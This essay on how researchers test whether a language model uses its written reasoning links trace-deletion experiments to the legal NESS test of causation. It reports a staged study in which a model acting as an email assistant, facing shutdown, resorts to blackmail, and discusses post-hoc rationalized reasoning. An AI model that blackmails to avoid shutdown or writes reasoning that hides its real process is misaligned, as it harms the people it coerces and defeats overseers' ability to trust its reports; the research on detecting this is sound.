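# Sufficiency and NESS-style tests of whether a language model used its written reasoning

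## What do deletion, truncation and corruption tests of a reasoning trace miss?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before it gives an answer. Models that write one tend to answer better, especially in mathematics, and people who check models for mistakes or misconduct often read the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how accurately a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. A model that writes five lines of algebra may take its answer from them, or it may have settled on the answer from the question alone and written the algebra to justify it, which is called post-hoc rationalization.

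Researchers cannot directly observe the process that produced a model's answer, so they experiment on the written reasoning. They delete a step, cut off the end or insert an error, then ask the model for its answer again and see whether it changes. These are necessity tests. A condition is necessary for a result if the result would not have come about without it. It is sufficient if, with everything else in place, it is enough to bring the result about. A condition can be sufficient without being necessary when something else would also have produced the result. For example, someone with two keys to her front door can lose either one and still get in. It would be odd to infer from this that she did not use the lost key last night, yet people often make the same inference about a reasoning trace when the model's answer stays the same after an edit.

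### A multiplication with a spare route

A toy case makes the trouble easy to check by hand. Suppose a reader can add but cannot multiply, not even by adding a number to itself over and over. It has to find 17 × 24, and it has this trace:

- a1: 17 × 20 = 340
- a2: 17 × 4 = 68
- b1: 24 × 10 = 240
- b2: 24 × 7 = 168
- c: both numbers are positive

The reader can split either number into parts and add the partial products. The a steps give 340 + 68 = 408, and the b steps give 240 + 168 = 408. The number 408 does not appear in the trace, so the reader cannot copy it.

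If we delete a1, the reader still has b1 and b2 and answers 408. If we delete b2 instead, it still has a1 and a2 and gives the same answer. Deleting any one of the five steps, including c, leaves the answer unchanged, so every single-step test shows no effect. But if we delete all five, the reader has nothing to add and gives no answer. The trace as a whole was necessary, although no single step was. The single-step test also gives the same result for c, which contributes nothing, as for a1, which may have supplied half of what the reader used to reach the answer.

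### Cutting the trace short and planting mistakes

The standard necessity tests date from 2023. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, sampling 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences, while a recent reasoning model often writes a hundred or more.

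In the early-answering test, each trace is cut after every sentence in turn, starting from an empty trace, and the model is asked for its answer each time. The share of answers that match the one given after the complete trace is plotted against the share of the trace supplied. The score is the area above this curve. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed, however early the trace was cut.

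In their adding-mistakes test, a second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the original model carried on from there. One problem called for 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. With the 24 changed to 20, the model worked out 6%, did not find 6% among the choices, and picked 4.67%. Here the model was plainly reading what stood in the trace. The scores for four of the eight benchmarks give an idea of the spread:

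| Benchmark | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions, 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three lowest-scoring benchmarks. When the answer stopped changing before the trace ended, Lanham and colleagues took this as a sign that the remaining steps were post-hoc. They noted that each test was meant to rule out one way of being unfaithful, and that they had no independent way to check the model's real process.

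Their best-known result is that, on seven of the eight benchmarks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. The numbers support only the narrower conclusion that the larger model needed its written reasoning less often to reach its answer. A more capable model has more ways to reach the same answer, so it would change its answer less often even if it used its written reasoning as much as the smaller model did.

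The results of early answering also depend on the order of the steps, as the multiplication shows. After a1 the reader has only 340 and cannot answer. After a2 it answers 408, and nothing later changes that, so the test marks b1, b2 and c as post-hoc. If the b steps come first, the test marks the a steps as post-hoc instead of the b steps, although the reader has the same five lines. The test shows when the answer first becomes available, but not which lines the reader used when it had all of them.

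This matters more for long traces, where models often go on for pages after they could have answered. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) measured the largest share of a correct trace that could be cut from the end while the model, forced to answer at once, still got the answer right. The share exceeded 60% for all four reasoning models tested on both mathematics benchmarks, and 90% on both for two of the models. Even on the hardest problems of one benchmark, it ranged from 46% to 85%. Some of the removable text will be a second derivation that the model would have used if the first had gone wrong, and some may be a check that the model did use in settling on its answer.

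Planting an error differs from removing a step because it introduces a competing result. Changing a1 to "17 × 20 = 350" makes the a steps give 418, while the b steps still give 408. The answer then depends on how the reader resolves the conflict. If the reader goes with the later sum, it still answers 408 and a1 looks unused.

Real traces often end with a line that states the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters tend to follow that stated answer rather than work out the conclusion again from the steps. Corrupting an early step while leaving "The answer is 408" at the end therefore mostly tests whether the model can read the last line. The paper recommends three safeguards for any corruption study: ask the question without a trace, establish what format the traces have, and try the corruption at every position.

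One remedy is to cut everything after the corrupted step. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this, corrupting steps at up to five positions in a trace and dropping all that follows. This removes the answer line and any later spare, but earlier spares survive. If b1 is corrupted and b2 and c are dropped, the reader still has a1 and a2. If a1 is corrupted and the rest is dropped, the answer disappears, but the cut alone would have had the same effect.

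### Deleting a step and letting the model write on

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models on two sets of hard mathematics problems. They removed a single step from the trace, replaced it with filler, or paraphrased it, while holding the rest of the trace fixed. In the vast majority of cases, these changes made no meaningful difference to whether the model reached the right answer. The researchers attributed this to redundancy, meaning that the model could recover the answer from other steps even when an important one had been altered.

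Deleting a sentence while holding the rest of the trace fixed often leaves its content in place, because the model wrote the later sentences after seeing the deleted one. Resampling also discards everything after the deleted sentence and has the model write many new continuations. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) worked this method out in detail in *Thought Anchors*. They took ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For every sentence, they compared the answers from 100 continuations that kept it with the answers from 100 that started just before it.

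There is an obvious snag. Asked to write on from just before a sentence, the model may write the same sentence again, in which case the comparison is between two copies of one thing. So they kept only the continuations whose replacement sentence differed in meaning from the original, as judged by a numerical similarity score. Their measure is

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tᵢ the one the model wrote in its place, A and A′ the answers with the original kept and replaced, and ≉ means "dissimilar". D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions lie, and is zero when they are identical.

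Resampling can reveal effects of a sentence that early answering misses. In one problem from the study, the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the trace at first heads for 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. At sentence 13 the model switches to converting the number to decimal, which leads it to 19. Resampling shows the chance of a correct answer jumping at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer immediately doesn't show the jump, because the model has only just begun the calculation.

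However, the filter checks only the sentence that directly replaces the deleted one, so the model can still write the missing content ten sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by intervening repeatedly and counting how many interventions it takes before the content stops reappearing, a count it calls resilience. It then measures importance using only continuations in which nothing similar comes back. Its main test case was a staged scenario in which a model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In some traces, the model resorts to blackmail. Under the ordinary measure, every category of sentence in those traces looked about equally important. When the content was kept from reappearing, sentences that set out a plan were clearly more important than the rest.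 Sentences about the model's own survival stopped reappearing after one to four interventions and had almost no effect on the outcome.

That is direct evidence that a backup can hide a cause from a necessity test and that removing the backup can reveal it. The same paper also gives a reason to distrust handwritten edits. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other traces mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail, whereas sentences with the same intended meaning that the model produced in context cut it by up to 100%. A corruption test that inserts foreign text may therefore find no effect because the model ignores that text.

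Still, this method removes only steps that resemble the original. When it forbids everything similar to "17 × 20 = 340", the reader goes on to find 24 × 10 and 24 × 7, which are too different to be excluded. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that their analyses need refinement to handle sentences that are overdetermined or have "independent sufficient causes".

The most recent resampling work puts a number on how rarely a step shows up at all. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, borrow a quantity from reinforcement learning called advantage:

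A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from text s, ends at its original answer, and Q(s, a) is the same probability after step a is added to the text. They estimated each probability from 50 continuations and called a step consequential if adding it changed the probability by more than 0.1, with at least 95% confidence. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, 1.8% of steps were consequential.

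Du and colleagues write that a step can have low advantage because the outcome was overdetermined or because the model said nothing useful, and the score does not distinguish the two. They therefore do not conclude that 98% of the text is padding. In their example, a model works out a logical formula. A step that computes one part of the formula may be logically indispensable and still have zero advantage, because the model would have computed that part correctly from any starting point. They insist that this is not a flaw, and they are right for their purpose, since advantage measures how much a step changes the answer one should expect from the model, but it is the wrong quantity for finding out whether the model used the step.

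### When each of two causes would have been enough

Philosophers of causation have for decades distinguished two forms of this problem, overdetermination and preemption, and the multiplication can illustrate both. In overdetermination, two causes operate at once, and each would have been enough without the other. This happens if the reader works through both pairs, gets 408 from each and answers. In preemption, one cause produces the result before a backup can act. This happens if the reader adds 340 and 68, answers 408 and stops before the b steps, though it would have gone on to them had a1 been missing. Every deletion test on this trace gives the same result in both cases, even though all four calculations contributed to the answer in the first and b1 and b2 did nothing in the second.

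Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, brought the problem to the study of neural networks. The paper examines the counterfactual theory of causation, which in its simplest form says that an event depends on a cause if it would have happened with the cause and would not have happened without it. Researchers assume this theory in most causal experiments on neural networks, where they switch off a component, such as a neuron, and look for a change in the output. Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks arrive together and the bottle shatters. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have shattered, so the simple rule implies that neither rock broke it, which is implausible.

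Mueller argues that switching things off one at a time systematically misses causes that have duplicates. Some kinds of information may be more prone to duplication than others, so whole classes of causes could drop out of the findings. This is more serious than missing causes at random, which would only leave the list somewhat incomplete. The problem largely remains even though effects in networks are a matter of degree. If either of two neurons alone pushes a third close to its ceiling, removing one hardly changes the third's activation, and a researcher who ignores effects below some threshold will discard both.

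Mueller's argument is about components inside a network, so applying it to text needs some care. By 2024, researchers had already found preemption inside models, in the form of "backup heads", parts of a model that take over when others fail. Mueller notes that simultaneous overdetermination had not yet been found in large language models. Parallel causes in a network usually add up, in which case each has a measurable effect. In written traces, duplicate content is not hard to find. In one trace that Nikankin and colleagues print, the model calculates that −7 × 3 = −21 and then repeats the figure several times before it stops. We can't tell from the text whether the model draws on all the copies or only one.

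Mueller seems too optimistic in saying that simple removal would reveal the first cause in a case of preemption and miss only the backup. That is true when the backup is weaker than the cause it replaces. But when the backup is a full substitute, as b1 and b2 are for a1 and a2, removing the first cause doesn't change the output, so the test misses the first cause too.

### What a null result can mean

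When deleting a step doesn't change the answer, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may not have used the step, as with c. It may have used the step while the text contained a backup, as may have happened with a1. Or the model may have had an internal backup. If the toy reader had memorized that 17 × 24 = 408, it would give the same answer with all five lines deleted, whether or not it had been following them. Internal backups can also be partial. A reader that can work out 17 × 4 but not 17 × 20 has an internal backup for a2 but not for a1.

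*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the internal case as two paths to the answer, one from the question through the trace and one directly from the question. When both are open, damaging the trace may not change the answer. The 0.02 on ARC Easy is probably an example of this, since the model got 96% of those questions right with no trace.

Published studies do not always distinguish steps the model ignored from steps whose content is restated elsewhere. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), researchers flagged steps as likely to be empty and replaced the text of each with text of the same length from a different trace. Accuracy changed by −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the same replacement at other steps lowered accuracy. They concluded that the model had "actively ignored" the flagged steps. The comparison with other steps strengthens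 the study because it shows that the flagged ones differ in some way. But the difference could be that their content is restated elsewhere, in which case replacing them would also have had almost no effect on accuracy. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that genuine reasoning along several routes would look decorative when researchers remove one step at a time.

Careful experimental design can rule out some of the explanations. Nikankin and colleagues kept only problems that the model got wrong at least four times out of five when asked to answer without a trace, which excludes cases where it simply knew the answer. They also removed any step that stated the answer or was enough to produce it alone. Then they searched for a small core of steps that still led to the right answer, but no longer did if any one of them was removed. With their best method, the core averaged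 between 18% and 31% of the steps leading up to the point where the model could first answer. So the models did depend on what they had written, even though deleting one step at a time had almost no effect. It is still unclear whether the models made up for a deleted step by using the neighbouring text or by filling the small gap unaided.

Mueller recommends testing sets of causes as well as single ones. This works on the multiplication example. Of the ten pairs of steps, deleting any of the four that take one step from each route destroys the answer, while deleting any of the other six leaves it unchanged. Deleting step c makes no difference in any combination. But a trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so nobody can test every subset, and a list of the subsets that matter would still need a rule for deciding from it whether each step was a cause. The NESS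 test, used in law, is such a rule. It counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Several recent step-level scores for traces add a sufficiency test for the same purpose.

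## What is the NESS test, and why did lawyers need it?

Courts encountered spare causes long before anyone edited a reasoning trace. In tort law, which deals with civil wrongs, a person who sues over an injury must show that the defendant's wrongful conduct caused it. Courts usually decide this with the but-for test, which counts the conduct as a cause if the injury would not have happened without it. Robertson (2009) cites an earlier scholar on the test's "virtual universality". The but-for test checks for necessity, as does deleting a step from a trace and asking the model for its answer again.

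The but-for test generally works. In the spring of 2011 Laura Doull saw her nurse practitioner three times for shortness of breath, and each time the nurse put it down to her asthma and allergies. In May a hospital found chronic blood clots in her lungs, and in 2015, aged 43, she died of complications from the disease that followed. The jury found the nurse negligent for missing the clots but decided that the negligence had not caused the harm. A defence expert had testified that the disease was already so advanced that a diagnosis that spring would have made no difference. Kafker (2021), in *Seth Doull & another vs. Anna C. Foster & another*, upheld the verdict for the highest court of Massachusetts and argued that the but-for test is most useful in cases with several possible causes, like this one, because it separates the causes from conduct that was merely careless.

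Suppose two campers, Rosaria and Vincenzo, each leave a campfire burning. Both fires escape, merge and destroy a hunting lodge, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. The lodge would still have burned without Rosaria's fire, and it would still have burned without Vincenzo's. Under the but-for test, neither camper caused the loss, so the owner can't recover damages from either, even though the owner would have won if only one of them had been careless.

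### Repairs that didn't hold

Some lawyers tried to save the but-for test by describing the injury in more detail. If we describe the loss as "destruction by two merged fires", it would not have happened without both fires, so each is a but-for cause. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that this assumes the conclusion by writing it into the description. The same method would make a man's hat a cause of his broken leg if we described the injury as "a broken leg suffered by a man in a hat".

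Another repair removes the candidates together. German lawyers have a formula for this: if removing each condition separately changes nothing, but removing all of them prevents the result, each one is a cause. Both campers are causes under this formula. But add to the group a tourist who was taking photographs nearby. Removing the tourist alone changes nothing, and removing all three people saves the lodge, so the tourist is a cause as well. (Deleting all five lines of the multiplication would implicate the useless line c in the same way.)

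American courts more often relied on a phrase. From the 1930s on, they could ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which allows a jury to hold both campers liable but gives it no method for deciding. Wright and Puppe call such phrases labels for an unexplained conclusion. That seems fair, because whether jurors call Rosaria's fire a substantial factor depends on whether they already think it was a cause.

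### From Hart and Honoré to Wright

In their 1959 treatise *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré still required a cause to be necessary, but for a set of conditions rather than for the result itself. They started from John Stuart Mill's point that an effect follows from a whole set of conditions and hardly ever from a single event. A fire, for example, needs fuel and oxygen as well as a spark. On their view, a condition is causally relevant if it belongs to a set that was jointly sufficient for the result, and "it is necessary because it is required to complete this set".

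Wright and Puppe distinguish three senses of "necessary", from strongest to weakest. A condition is strictly necessary if the effect never occurs without it. Almost no condition meets this standard, because most effects can be caused in several ways, as when houses burn down for different reasons. A condition is strongly necessary if this particular effect would not have occurred on this occasion without it, which is the but-for test. Hart and Honoré used the weak sense, in which a condition is necessary if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the effect, but would not have been sufficient without it.

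Few lawyers noticed the definition, which Hart and Honoré treated as a preliminary. Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* describes their main project as showing that the courts' line between causes and "mere conditions" rests on distinctions that people already draw in ordinary life. Most discussion of their book focused on that project.

Philosophers usually credit the idea to J.L. Mackie instead. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, since a fire also required inflammable material nearby and no working sprinkler in the right spot. But together with those other conditions it was enough, and without it they were not. Mackie called this an INUS condition: an *i*nsufficient but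 *n*ecessary part of a condition that is itself *u*nnecessary but *s*ufficient. More formally, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y,

(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. In the example A is the short-circuit, X is the inflammable material and the missing sprinkler, and Y covers all the other ways in which the house could have caught fire.

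Mackie did not use this account to solve the problem of the two campers, although it looks as if it could. He thought that saying A caused P on a particular occasion usually implies four things: A is at least an INUS condition of P, A was present, X was present, and every sufficient condition that does not include A was absent. The last requirement excludes overdetermination. If lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp drops a lit cigarette in the same place, each event rules out the other as a cause, so neither caused the fire. Mackie accepted this. He thought that if two bullets passed through a man's heart at the same moment, people would hesitate to say that either bullet killed him, and that our ordinary concept of a cause leaves such cases open.

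A judge has to decide whether a condition caused a harm, because somebody has to bear the loss. Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, started from Hart and Honoré's account, dropped their attempt to count only some relevant conditions as causes, and named the test NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In Wright's formulation, a condition caused a particular result exactly when it belonged to some group of earlier conditions, all of which really held, that was enough for the result but would not have been enough without it. Ingeborg Puppe, a German criminal lawyer, had published much the same test in 1980, and neither knew of the other's work.

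The definition requires the conditions to be actual ones, so nobody has to imagine what else might have happened if a driver had slowed down or stayed at home. It also requires only one suitable set, so other sufficient sets may be present at the same time, which Mackie's fourth requirement ruled out.

### Three deaths and a hunting lodge

In the hunting lodge case, one set of conditions includes Rosaria's fire, the lodge itself, oxygen, dry forest, a stiff wind, and the absence of heavy rain or a fire brigade that could have stopped the fire, but not Vincenzo's fire. These conditions all held and were together enough to destroy the lodge. Without Rosaria's fire, the other conditions in the set would not have been enough, so her fire was a necessary element of a sufficient set, and therefore a cause. Vincenzo's fire was also a cause, because the same reasoning applies to a set with his fire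 in place of hers.

The larger set that contains both fires is sufficient too, but neither fire is necessary to it, so we can't use it to decide whether either fire was a cause. Any of these sets remains sufficient if we add the tourist, but it was already sufficient without him. He is therefore not necessary to any of them, and the NESS test excludes him, which the German formula could not do. The test does count oxygen as a cause, but Wright accepts this because a court only asks about the defendant's wrongful conduct.

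The case of the poisoned tea is harder. Three people, each unaware of the others, put one drop of poison into a man's cup. Two drops are enough to kill him, and he drinks all three. No single drop was necessary for his death, since the other two would have killed him, and none was sufficient on its own, since it takes two to kill him. Many courts that recognize the problem of the two fires accept a condition as a cause if it was either necessary or sufficient on its own. Even under that rule, none of the three poisoners caused the death, although the man plainly died of poison.

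The NESS test counts each of the three drops as a cause. The first and second drops, the man's drinking the tea, and the lack of an antidote form a sufficient set, which would not have been sufficient without the first drop. The first drop was therefore a cause, and the same reasoning with other pairs of drops shows that the second and third were too. Wright and Puppe make the point with three votes for a motion that needed only two, and with three equal sources of fire, water or noise where two would have done the damage. They stress that the third drop is still treated as having been in the tea even when it is left out of the set. Anyone applying the test must therefore check that it did not interfere with the other two, as it would have if it had contained the antidote.

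In the last case, a woman swallows a lethal dose of a poison that has no antidote and would kill her within hours, but someone else shoots her dead before it acts. The shot was a cause because it was a necessary part of a sufficient set: the shot, her being alive and in its path, and the absence of anything to stop the bullet. The poison was not a cause, though it seems to pass the same test. A lethal dose with no antidote guaranteed her death, so it looks like a sufficient set, and the dose is necessary to it.

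Wright denies that the poison was a cause because he uses "sufficient" in a strict sense. Every condition for death by poisoning must actually have occurred, including that the victim stays alive while the poison works through her body. It is not enough that the conditions guaranteed a death sooner or later. The shot removed the condition that she stay alive, so only the set for death by shooting was complete. Wright and Puppe use an axe instead of a gun in their version, and they treat a fire that reaches a house already in ashes the same way, since there was no house left to burn. A well-known objection is that this strict sense of "sufficient" relies on the notion of a cause that the test is supposed to explain. The next section discusses this objection.

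This strictness makes the test harder to apply. Neyers (2004), in *Loss of a Chance et al*, an email to a discussion list on private law, remarks that a person using the test as Wright explains it must first decide whether the causes overlapped or one preempted the other. Investigators who know only that the woman had poison in her stomach and a bullet in her heart cannot use the test to find out which killed her, so they need a pathologist.

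Some defenders of the but-for test try to handle the shooting by taking the time of death into account. They argue that killing someone means shortening a life, and the bullet killed the woman hours before the poison would have. Wright and Puppe answer with an old puzzle about a desert traveller. One enemy poisons his water, another empties the canteen without knowing about the poison, and the traveller dies of thirst. He may well have lived longer than if he had drunk the water, but thirst still killed him.

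Applied to these cases, the rules give the following causes:

| Rule | Two fires | Three drops, two enough | Poison, then shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | neither fire | no drop | neither |
| German formula (remove them together) | both fires | all three drops | poison and shot |
| Mackie's four requirements | neither fire | no drop | shot only |
| NESS test | both fires | all three drops | shot only |

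### What courts have done with it

The test appears most prominently in the Restatement (Third) of Torts. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes Restatements as summaries of American law, which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 26 of the 2010 volume keeps the but-for test as the general rule. Section 27 adds an exception for cases with several acts. If each act alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm "at the same time" in the absence of the others, each counts as a cause. The official comments on the two sections rely on the NESS analysis and use the term "causal sets" for groups of conditions that together were enough for the harm.

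Wright and Puppe complain that section 27 was supposed to summarize the comments but doesn't. A judge who reads the rule without the comments could get both of their cases wrong. In the first, the poison would have killed the woman if nobody had shot her, so only an ambiguous phrase about timing, and the comments, keep the poisoner from counting as a cause. In the tea case, no single drop would have been a but-for cause if both of the others had been absent, so section 27, read literally, doesn't cover any of the three poisoners.

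A Massachusetts court did something similar in the Doull case. It adopted the approach of section 27 and dropped the phrase "substantial factor", except in cases about asbestos and other toxic substances, which it did not decide. Kafker wrote that in the rare case with more than one sufficient cause, the judge should tell the jury the story of Rosaria and Vincenzo. The judge should then explain that competing causes establish causation if each is "sufficient without the other" and all are operating when the harm occurs. This test counts each of the fires as a cause, and its timing requirement rules out the poisoner.

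Kafker mentioned causal sets only in a footnote, as a novel and optional aid to thinking. He insisted that a defendant would still be a factual cause only if the harm would not have happened without the defendant's actions. This requirement removes what distinguishes the NESS test from the but-for test. If three campers' fires merged and any two would have been enough to destroy the lodge, no fire would pass the but-for test, and none would be sufficient alone. On the most natural reading of the opinion, all three campers would escape liability. The court may not have worried about this, since it called cases with multiple sufficient causes "exceedingly rare". Wright and Puppe say they are not rare, and cite decisions from several countries on votes, pollution and fires. Two of the five justices agreed with the result but would have kept the old "substantial factor" instruction for cases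 with several causes.

Other courts have gone further and accepted the NESS criterion. Wright and Puppe list one federal appeals court that did so in 2012, when it ordered restitution in a child pornography case, and another that did so in 2009 but held that the plaintiffs had not met it. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports general acceptance among academics and growing acceptance among courts "made aware of it". Wright is not a neutral source, and his claim about courts is quite limited because most have not been made aware of the criterion.

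That was certainly so in Scotland when West, in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, proposed replacing the but-for test and all its exceptions with NESS. West repeats another scholar's observation that an internet search for the name mostly turns up Loch Ness. He judges a test of causation by whether it limits liability, gives clear and consistent results, and is fair to the injured person. The but-for test limits liability well and is clear, but it is unfair when, for instance, two hunters shoot a hill-walker at the same moment. The judges' exceptions are fairer but vague. In a 1956 case, for example, a worker had inhaled silica dust from several sources, and it was enough that his employer's share of the dust had made a "material contribution" to his disease. West argues that NESS meets all three criteria.

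He is most convincing about the hunters. In another of his examples, several employers exposed a man to asbestos and he developed a cancer caused by it, but medical science could not establish which exposure had started the disease. The difficulty there is missing evidence. The NESS test defines a cause, but if a single fibre may have started the cancer, the test cannot show which employer's fibre it was.

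The problem of the two fires also arises in discrimination law. Suppose an employer dismisses a woman because she is often late and because of her race, and either reason alone would have been enough. Under the but-for test, her race was not a cause of the dismissal. American law also has a looser standard, under which race need only be a "motivating factor". Bavli (2021), in *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law*, regards both standards as deeply flawed and proposes one based on NESS, which requires necessity in a less restrictive form. Race then counts as a cause if some set of the employer's actual reasons was enough for the dismissal but would not have been enough without race.

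This is hard to prove about a person's reasons, because nobody can measure how much each reason weighed. Merging fires of unknown size pose the same problem. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright proposed a more practical way to put the question to jurors. As Wright and Puppe explain the simplified version, we work out the minimal sufficient set only for the general causal law. We then count as a cause anything that actually formed part of the law's fulfilment, even if there was more of it than the law required. For a decision, it is enough to show that the person considered a piece of information and that it counted in favour of what he decided. Puppe doesn't believe that causal laws govern human decisions, but she reaches the same conclusion, because she holds that to cause a decision is to give someone a reason that he accepts, even if he has others.

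### The one-litre neighbour

Weigand (2019), a lawyer who later represented the defendants in the Doull case, objects in *Tort Law* that causal sets allow a court to find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause of the harm nor sufficient for it. Weigand considers this an unacceptable weakening of the link between wrongdoing and liability. The objection is too broad, because it would also rule out every drop in the poisoned tea as a cause. Weigand suggests that courts can handle the unusual cases through the rules on people who act together or at the same time. But the three poisoners had no common plan, and a court would still need some reason to think that each of them contributed before holding them all liable for acting at the same time.

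The complaint has more force against trivial contributions. If one person puts two drops of poison in the tea and another puts in one, the two drops are necessary and sufficient for the man's death. The single drop is neither, and at first sight it is not a NESS condition either, because any set that contains both of the other drops is sufficient without it. Wright still counts it as a cause. He describes the larger contribution, accurately, as "at least one drop". At least one drop from the first person and one from the second make a sufficient set, and this set needs the second person's drop. He argues that the physical process is the same as it was with three poisoners, because the tea contains the same three drops and it can't matter to the man's body who supplied them.

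The reasoning that seems convincing for the tea applies at any scale. Suppose 1,000 litres of water will ruin a cellar, and one neighbour lets in 1,000 litres while another lets in a single litre. If we describe the first contribution as "at least 999 litres", the one-litre neighbour is also a cause of the ruined cellar. In Wright and Puppe's account of their disagreement, however, Puppe insists on applying the test to each condition as it actually was. She would not count a contribution as a cause if it was too small by itself and another was large enough on its own.

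Wright replies that triviality is a question of responsibility, not causation. The neighbour did contribute to the flood, but the law generally excuses him under section 36 of the Restatement because his contribution was trivial beside the other one. Kafker likewise treats trivial causes as a matter of legal rather than factual causation. This works for a court, which always asks afterwards whether the defendant should be liable for what he helped to cause. The NESS test itself does not include section 36's exception, so anyone who uses it for another purpose will need a separate measure of how much each cause contributed.

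## What does "sufficient" have to mean for the NESS test to work?

The NESS test excludes the poison as a cause of death in the case of the woman who was poisoned and then shot, but only because Wright uses "sufficient" in a strict sense, which requires her to be alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, points out that the test looks formal but leaves "sufficient" undefined. He agrees that her being alive matters but doesn't see how adding that condition helps. Once someone has poisoned her tea and she has drunk it, either the poison kills her or she is already dead when it would take effect. She dies either way, so on the most obvious meaning of "sufficient", the poisoning and the drinking are sufficient without the condition that she be alive.

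The list of conditions may also have no natural end. If some people are immune to the poison, the set must include that she isn't immune, and if there is an antidote, that nobody gave it to her. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, describe a train collision that a switchman could have prevented by pulling a switch. The collision also required that Bill Gates not be standing behind the switchman to check on him, so Gates's absence is as much a NESS condition as the switchman's failure. They don't think this matters much, since a court has other rules for choosing among causes, and they are more worried about what "sufficient" means.

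### Guaranteeing a result and bringing it about

Fumerton and Kress call X lawfully sufficient for Y if X and the laws of nature together entail Y, but neither does alone. This relation can hold from an effect to one of its causes. Fires occur only where there is oxygen, so a fire is lawfully sufficient for the presence of oxygen, although it doesn't produce any. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, the length of a flagpole's shadow is lawfully sufficient for the pole's height, but doesn't cause it. Conditions are causally sufficient only if they bring about the result.

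This difference changes the result in a case that Wright discusses. A bridge collapses into a river and stops a ship from reaching port. Further up, a second bridge has also collapsed and would have stopped the ship if the first had not. Wright denies that the second collapse delayed the ship, because the ship never got that far. But Fumerton and Kress note that the second bridge blocked the channel, the ship was below it, and there was no other route. These facts and the laws of nature entail that the ship didn't reach port. Without the second collapse, the remaining facts don't entail it. If "sufficient" means lawfully sufficient, the second collapse therefore passes the NESS test.

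In *The Cement of the Universe* (1974), Mackie describes factory hooters that sound in Manchester at five o'clock, a moment before workers in London stop work. Nobody in London can hear the hooters, so they are only a sign of the time and don't cause the Londoners to stop. But they belong to a set of conditions that is lawfully sufficient for the Londoners to stop: the hooters sound, nothing is present that would make them sound at any other time, and everything is in place for Londoners to stop work at five. Together, these conditions imply that it is five o'clock and that the Londoners stop. Without the hooters they don't, because nothing else in the set fixes the time. The hooters are therefore a necessary element of a lawfully sufficient set. Requiring causes to come first doesn't help, since the hooters do come first. The clock reaching five causes both events, and a post-hoc rationalization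 could likewise share a cause with the model's answer.

Requiring causal sufficiency would fix the problem, but Fumerton and Kress object that Wright set out to explain causation, and that using the idea of a causal law to do so is "nearly tantamount to defining causation as causation". If Wright relies on lawful sufficiency instead, he can't exclude the second bridge.

Wright responds by describing causal laws in more detail, in a 2011 passage that Beckers (2020) quotes at length in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*. On his account, a causal law is learned from experience and has an "if" part and a "then" part. Whenever all the conditions in the "if" part hold, the "then" part follows at once, whatever else is the case, and it would not follow from fewer of them. A set is causally sufficient when every condition in the "if" part of such a law actually held. The law about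 blocked rivers requires a ship at the obstruction, so the second bridge does not count as a cause, and the poison is ruled out in the same way.

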